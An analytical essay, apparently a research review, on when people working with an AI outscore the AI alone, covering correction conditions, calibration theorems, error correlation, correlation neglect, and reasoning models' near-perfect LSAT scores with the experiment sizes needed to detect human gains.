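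The conditions become simpler if people never depart from an answer that they and the AI share. On a yes-or-no question, this rules out patterns 001 and 110, leaving p101 > p010 and p011 > p100, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, respectively. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone is enough, since a pair that beats the AI must also beat the person. Human Correction means that when people stick to their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.

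Some of their other results assume that the person and the AI judge independently and that both do better than chance. The two conditions above need neither assumption, because they depend only on counts of outcomes.

### Does a strong AI stop people from correcting it?

Campagner and colleagues found strong synergy in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians' first judgments, and Human Correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

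Their counts point to a different explanation. Adding up the cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed at first gives the following.

| When the clinician and the AI disagreed | Four studies without synergy | Three studies with synergy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 63% | 43% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when it was right | 86% | 69% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when it was wrong | 66% | 37% |

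Clinicians in the four studies without synergy rarely gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed. They were less accurate than the AI mainly because they also kept most of their wrong answers. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so this reluctance to switch lowered their accuracy. In all three studies with synergy, the clinicians' first judgments were slightly more accurate than the AI's.

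The clinicians in these studies would have scored higher by following the AI more often. In other settings, though, a strong AI may well discourage people from correcting it, as seems to have happened with the ChatGPT users who pasted in LSAT problems and took the answer.

### Why calibrated confidence isn't enough

A rule that uses only overall accuracies can't distinguish Ana from Ben. Both have *h* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8, so the sensible policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 80 in both cases and no synergy. It seems that a rule should do better if it also uses each party's confidence on each question.

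Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that even this can't guarantee an improvement. They consider yes-or-no questions and parties who are *calibrated*, meaning that when they give "yes" a 90 percent chance, the answer is yes 90 percent of the time. A rule *R* takes the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and returns yes or no. Suppose the rule never does worse than the less accurate party:

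accuracy(R) ≥ min(accuracy₁, accuracy₂) in every possible situation

If the rule R(p₁, p₂) is never to score lower than both parties, it must always follow the same one, either rounding p₁ to yes or no in every case or rounding p₂ in every case. The only exceptions are exact ties and cases in which one party is completely certain.

For example, consider the rule "follow whoever is more confident" on these 250 questions.

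| Questions | Person's score | AI's score | Score from following the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 where the person is 90% sure and the AI 67% | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 where the AI is 90% sure and the person 67% | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 where both are 67% sure and give the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total* | *190* | *190* | *180* |

Both parties are calibrated. The person is 67 percent sure on 150 questions and right on 100 of them, and the same is true of the AI. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong. So confidence that is accurate on average can be badly misleading on the questions where the parties disagree, which are the only ones where the rule affects the answer.

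Campagner and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that rules based on overall accuracies can't generally achieve synergy, but it also covers rules that use confidence in each case. It doesn't show that synergy is impossible, since the same rule could do well on another set of questions, and people can learn from feedback when to trust themselves in a disagreement. Peng and colleagues also point out that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is certain, so one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. A person who finds a definite flaw in a chatbot's argument about an LSAT passage comes close to this.

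### How much correlation is too much?

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tries to determine how similar two parties' errors can be before combining their answers no longer helps. It measures similarity by the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they miss exactly the same questions and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The correlation is 0.51 for Ana and the AI and −0.26 for Ben and the AI. The paper's model assumes a yes-or-no question, evidence that follows bell curves, and a rule for combining answers that uses only the two answers and confidence figures.

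They conclude that no such rule can beat the better party once the correlation reaches a threshold. For two equally accurate parties who do only slightly better than chance, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy. In one of their examples, two radiologists are each right 75 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, so they probably can't gain anything by combining their opinions.

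This conclusion is too strong even in their own model. If two equally accurate parties' evidence follows a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, averaging it multiplies its strength by √(2/(1 + r)), which is greater than 1 unless the evidence is identical. The two radiologists would gain about a quarter of a percentage point.

The formula also gives odd results away from 50 percent accuracy, where Guo, Wu and Yiu describe it as approximate. For two partners of equal accuracy *a*, it gives a threshold of a²/(1 − a), which rises with accuracy, although they write that more accurate partners need less similar errors. Above about 62 percent accuracy, the threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, so any correlation would meet it.

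Their data support a milder conclusion, that when errors are highly correlated, the gain from combining answers is probably too small to notice. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, combining answers raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the correlation was below the threshold. When it was above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, which could be chance. The gains were also larger when one party was much better than the other at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

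### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much evidence an AI's agreement provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who doesn't realize that an AI's recommendation already takes the patient's key test results into account, and so counts those results twice. This is *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. On the library question, a reader might lean toward (D) because borrowers with large fines had stayed away. If a chatbot recommends (D) for the same reason, the reader may feel twice as sure even though the chatbot has added no new evidence.

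Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, developed this into a model that they could test. It assumes a question with two equally likely answers and evidence that follows bell curves. The person and the AI each add up their evidence into a score, ℓ_H for the person and ℓ_A for the AI, which is positive if it favors one answer and negative if it favors the other. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

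ℓ_H + β·ℓ_A

where β is how much they trust the AI, and 1 means they take its evidence at face value. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

Someone who combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly would never do worse than the AI, but someone who ignores the overlap between the two can. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time alone and fully trusts the AI. Under the model, if they already have half of the AI's evidence, the AI alone beats the pair once its accuracy exceeds about 63 percent. If they have only a tenth of it, the AI's accuracy has to exceed 73 percent. A weak AI can also make the person less accurate than they would be alone. This happens if they already have 90 percent of its evidence and it is right less than about 59 percent of the time.

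Kong and colleagues call the range where the AI alone does best the *automation* region. They looked for it in the *ChatBench* data, using only cases where people answered first and the chatbot then recommended a definite answer. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 percent of the time and people with GPT-4o 85.1 percent, which puts it in the automation region. Llama alone scored 78.7 percent and people with Llama 79.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the regions by comparing these scores, so GPT-4o's placement doesn't depend on the thresholds in their model.

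Correlation neglect doesn't seem to have been the main reason people scored lower than GPT-4o. The data rule out complete neglect, and the estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The larger problem was undertrust, since people gave the AI's evidence only about 28 percent of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they chose its answer 70 percent of the time. A simulated rule that weighed people's confidence against GPT-4o's record on each question chose it 92 percent of the time and scored 87.7 percent, which is 2.6 points more than people scored but slightly less than GPT-4o alone.

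For Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than people did. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

A small overlap also doesn't mean the person has much to add, because λ is a share of the *AI's* evidence. If the AI has 100 pieces of evidence and the person's only evidence is seven of those pieces, the overlap is 7 percent, but the person has nothing the AI lacks.

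### What changes with five answers

All these models assume two possible answers, so if the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. On an LSAT question, they can choose different wrong answers.

When questions have more than two possible answers, Human Correction can hold without synergy. Campagner and colleagues also define Human Correction by how often the AI is wrong when the person overrules it. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as how often the person is right, but on a multiple-choice question the person can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose someone overrules a chatbot on ten LSAT questions. The chatbot had got six of them wrong, and the person finds the right answer to only three of those six. Human Correction holds by this definition because the chatbot was wrong more often than right, yet the pair gains three points and loses four. The two conditions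 on the eight patterns still work because they depend only on whether each answer was right.

Agreement between a person and an AI can be more informative when questions have more answer options. If the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, the person gets 60 right, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on eight. With two options per question, they choose the same wrong answer on all eight, so their shared answers are right 86 percent of the time. With five options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the four incorrect ones, they choose the same wrong answer on only two of the eight, so their shared answers are right 96 percent of the time.

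Good test questions reduce this benefit because they contain a tempting wrong answer, like (D). If everyone who misses a question picks the same wrong option, the extra options make no difference. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), which tests AI models on reasoning questions, found that the models' errors matched people's most common wrong answers more often on harder questions. On those questions, a person and a chatbot may pick the same wrong answer, which gives the person no reason to recheck it.

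Guo, Wu and Yiu extend their threshold to more options by dividing it by √(K − 1), where *K* is the number of options, so the threshold for five options is half the threshold for two. This fits their data well for 10 and 16 image categories, but those categories don't include wrong answers designed to be tempting. The theorem of Peng and colleagues is no more encouraging for a five-answer test than for a two-answer test, because the 250-question example still works if three of the five answers are obviously wrong.

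### What changes when the chatbot answers first

Ana's and Ben's tables and the eight patterns require an answer that the person formed before seeing the AI's. Most people who paste a question into a chatbot never form one. Researchers can still tell whether the pair beats the chatbot by comparing the chatbot's answer with the final one. But they can't tell whether a person who gave a wrong answer had abandoned a right one or never had it.

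Reading the chatbot's argument first can also change which mistakes people make. Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. Their overall accuracy was 61.7 percent, almost the same as that of people without help. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, they were right only 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for the unaided group. Always choosing the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would give a score of about 72 percent with this group, compared with 78 percent with the unaided group. It isn't clear from the study's records that people were randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them may have contributed.

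When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, people seldom picked the right one. Of those who chose one of its suggestions, 11 percent picked the right one on questions about whether a chatbot was lying, and 16 percent did on questions about which reply someone would prefer.

An argument can also help people find an answer they wouldn't have reached alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude conversations that produce new answers, but Campagner and colleagues use pattern 001 for cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first and the final decision was right. The orthopedists in the X-ray study reached the right diagnosis in 10 of 14 such cases. The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions may have done something similar, since they corrected more of its errors than students who saw only its recommended answer. Measuring error overlap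 on unaided answers would miss both the corrections that an argument prompts and those it prevents.

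## Chatbots that answer nearly every LSAT question correctly

A person can add points only on questions the chatbot gets wrong, even if the two make very different mistakes. GPT-4o missed about six of the twenty older LSAT problems. The best models Ku tested missed only one or two questions in a hundred.

Ku tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT, which the Law School Admission Council later made public, and on 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests. The scored test now has two Logical Reasoning sections of 25 or 26 questions each and a Reading Comprehension section of 27. The April 2025 test had 77 questions.

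All eight are *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a thinking trace, before they answer. Earlier chatbots could reason step by step if a user asked them to. Developers train reasoning models to do so by default, mostly by giving them many problems and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer. The two smallest models in the table learned by imitating the thinking traces of a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

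| Model | April 2025 test (77 questions) | Earlier tests (1,037 questions) | Earlier tests, Logical Reasoning only (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% | 57.0% |
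| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% | 54.0% |

LSAC converts the number of correct answers to a score between 120 and 180. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, for a score of 180. GPT-5 missed one, which also gives 180 on this test. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 149, at the 40th percentile of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, at the 88th. The median score for people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

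Kimi's perfect score was partly luck. It got 76 and 74 of the 77 questions right with two other prompts, 76 when Ku shuffled the answer choices, and 75 on a repeat run. If errors were random, a model with the average of all five scores would get every question right about a quarter of the time. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes.

### Checks on the scores

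Ku chose the April 2025 test to rule out memorized questions, because developers say each model's training data ends before that date. The models could have seen the earlier tests, but the six larger models scored about the same on both sets. Gemini had the biggest advantage on the earlier tests, at 2.5 points, or about two questions on a 77-question test. Memorization therefore can't explain much of these scores, though 77 questions are too few to rule out that it added a point or two.

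The wording of the prompt made little difference either. GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent on the earlier tests when Ku simply asked for the answer, and 98.6 percent both when Ku described an expert's method and when Ku demanded a single letter. GPT-4o had scored many points lower on math in *ChatBench* when it had to reply with a letter, but a reasoning model works through the problem in its thinking trace before replying. Shuffling the answer choices changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five of the 1,037 questions.

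Switching off the thinking phase had a larger effect. GPT-5's errors on the earlier tests rose from about 12 to 47, and Claude Opus 4's from about 22 to 48. Most of the additional errors were in Logical Reasoning. Both models still got more than 95 percent of the questions right. The two small models, which have a thinking phase, got fewer than two-thirds right, so a thinking phase alone isn't enough for a high score.

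### How much a person could still add

Suppose people correct 47.5 percent of GPT-5's errors, as the best group did in the 2026 experiment where the advice was right 60 percent of the time. With GPT-5 at 98.8 percent, the break-even condition becomes

0.012 × 0.475 > 0.988 × (1 − g)

where *g* is the retention rate. People would have to spoil fewer than 0.6 percent of GPT-5's correct answers, or about one in 170.

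On a 77-question test, GPT-5 would make about one error. People working with it would gain less than half a question on average if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and doing so once every two tests would erase that gain. The best group in the 2026 experiment changed 13 of 120 correct answers to wrong ones. If they kept correct answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates with GPT-5, they would score about 89 percent, ten percentage points less than GPT-5 alone. They would surely reject fewer answers from a chatbot that was nearly always right, but they would have to reject far fewer to outscore it.

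Even someone who corrected all of the chatbot's errors and changed none of its correct answers would score only 1.2 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone. That gain might not raise the LSAT score at all, because a test-taker could miss one question on the April 2025 test and still get the top score of 180.

### How large an experiment would have to be

A gain this small is hard to detect. The most efficient method is to show people fixed answers from GPT-5 and count how many they correct and how many they spoil. If *p* is the share of all answers that people rescue and *s* the share they spoil, the number of answers needed is about

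N = 7.84 · (p + s)/(p − s)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. The table again assumes that people correct 47.5 percent of GPT-5's errors.

| Share of correct answers spoiled | Lead over GPT-5, in percentage points | Answers needed | People needed, at 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 1,400 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 2,400 | 120 |
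| 0.3% | 0.27 | 9,100 | 450 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 144,000 | 7,200 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every answer is to a different question. If everyone got the same twenty questions, GPT-5 would have a 79 percent chance of answering them all correctly, and then nobody could beat it, no matter how many people took part.

The number of questions therefore limits a study as much as the number of people does. On a set of 1,037 questions, the chatbot would make about 12 errors, give or take three or four. If people changed 0.3 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, they would still get about three more questions right than the chatbot alone, give or take about 1.7 because the number of chatbot errors varies by chance. Even with unlimited participants, a study would need roughly 2,800 different questions, or 36 complete LSATs, to have a good chance of detecting that lead.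 With 5,000 questions, about 720 people would be enough if each answered twenty.

Letting people converse freely with GPT-5 would make the comparison harder, because researchers would have to measure GPT-5's solo score in separate runs. GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent on the 1,037 questions in one run and 97.3 percent in another. That 1.5-point difference is more than five times the 0.27-point lead the experiment would be trying to detect.

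Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when the AI makes so few errors. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports annotation problems in AR-LSAT, a public collection of logic puzzles that the LSAT used to include, and provides a corrected test set of 229 questions. If three or four of GPT-5's 12 apparent errors were really errors in the key, they would distort any estimate of how often people correct GPT-5's mistakes.

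### Why did GPT-4o miss so many?

GPT-4o averaged 13.65 out of 20 on the older problems, or 68 percent, about 30 percentage points below GPT-5's score on Ku's questions. Most of that gap could reflect GPT-4o being a weaker model. GPT-4, which belongs to the same generation, scored 163 on the LSAT, which usually requires answering about three-quarters of the questions correctly. On a test of only twenty questions, the choice of questions can easily move a score by ten percentage points. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, though, because its test included logic puzzles, which may have lowered its score.

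GPT-4o's lack of a thinking phase probably explains less. In the earlier tests, switching that phase off lowered the Logical Reasoning scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by about four points. The effect on GPT-4o may have been larger, since newer models can benefit from their training in reasoning even when they answer immediately.

The questions may also explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues used twenty problems that originally come from a 1993 preparation guide, and GPT-4o probably missed about four of them nearly every time. It would then have gotten about 85 percent of the other sixteen right. If the four questions are faulty, they account for more than half of the gap, but they may also be sound questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve.

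ChatGPT-5 apparently missed at least four of the twenty questions that Bansal and colleagues took from a preparation book, another sign that such questions can differ from recent official ones. A model that gets 99 percent of questions right would miss four or more of twenty less than once in 20,000 tries. A model that gets 95 percent right, which is roughly GPT-5's score without thinking, would do so about once in 60 tries. The book's questions may therefore be harder for GPT-5 than recent LSAT questions, or some of the official answers may be disputable.

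Running a current model on Fernandes and colleagues' problems would help explain GPT-4o's score, but nobody seems to have published such a result. If the model got all twenty right, the main problem was GPT-4o. If it kept missing the same four and gave good arguments for its answers, the answer key would more likely be wrong.

### Experiments that leave room for people

Researchers can still study synergy by making the AI fail more often, most simply by using a smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gets 54 percent of the earlier Logical Reasoning questions right, so people working with it would outperform it alone if their recovery rate were more than about 1.2 times their spoiling rate.

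Some of the small models' errors also look easy to catch. In one question from the April 2025 test, a researcher argues that New France issued paper currency before Massachusetts did, because it paid soldiers with playing cards in 1685. The correct answer, the assumption that would complete the argument, is that the cards were made of paper. The 7B model chose that people in Massachusetts had no playing cards before 1690. The 8B model wavered between two other wrong answers, and its thinking trace includes a remark that it was going in circles. A person who read either trace would have good reason to doubt the answer.

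The results of an experiment with a model like this would apply to people who run small models on their own computers, but not to people who use a leading chatbot. Software can also catch some of a small model's errors. Ku trained the 7B model to grade thinking traces, using 209 questions with official explanations. Choosing the best-graded of five attempts raised its score on the April 2025 test from 51.9 to 63.6 percent, so a person would have to beat 63.6 percent to show that including them helped.

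Researchers could also keep the strong model and write harder questions. Turing's *Stress-Testing Frontier Models with 2K+ Expert-Written LSAT Questions* describes more than 2,000 questions the company wrote for an AI lab to make models such as GPT-5 fail. Common failures included misreading negations and reversing conditionals, for example treating "if it rains, the match is off" as "if the match is off, it rained". People might be good at catching such errors. But Turing doesn't say how many questions its writers tried before they had 2,000 that made the models fail, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter such errors.

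A researcher who keeps only the questions an AI fails will also keep questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose that out of 1,000 new questions, ten have a wrong key and GPT-5 gives the better answer to all ten, but it makes real errors on ten others. The researcher will keep twenty questions, and on half of them GPT-5 will have made no error to correct. Turing had experts and an automated reviewer check its questions, which should reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

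It might be better to choose questions on which people do unexpectedly well compared with chatbots. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* adapts a method that test designers use to detect bias. A question shows differential item functioning if two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. The paper compares human learners with six chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and 5.2, to help teachers see which questions are most open to cheating with AI. Questions that favor people would give them the best chance of correcting a chatbot, but a good result on those questions would be weak evidence about performance on a whole test.

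All of these designs can measure how often people correct wrong answers and how often they keep right ones. Both rates probably depend on how often people expect the chatbot to be wrong, so putting them into the formula with a chatbot's real accuracy, as in the estimate of 89 percent above, may give an inaccurate result. Someone who has seen the chatbot fail on four questions out of ten will check it more carefully than someone who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row.

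For leading chatbots, it would be more realistic to have people focus on questions the chatbot answers inconsistently. In Ku's five runs, GPT-5's answers varied on about 75 of the 1,037 questions. Its first answer to those 75 was right at most 76 percent of the time, which leaves people many errors to correct. But taking its most common answer across the five runs leaves only ten errors in the whole set, so people would have to correct some of those ten to do better.

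The most direct test of ordinary use would keep the chatbot's errors as rare as they really are. GPT-5 would make two or three errors in 200 questions, and each participant would need more than four and a half hours to answer that many at the LSAT's pace.
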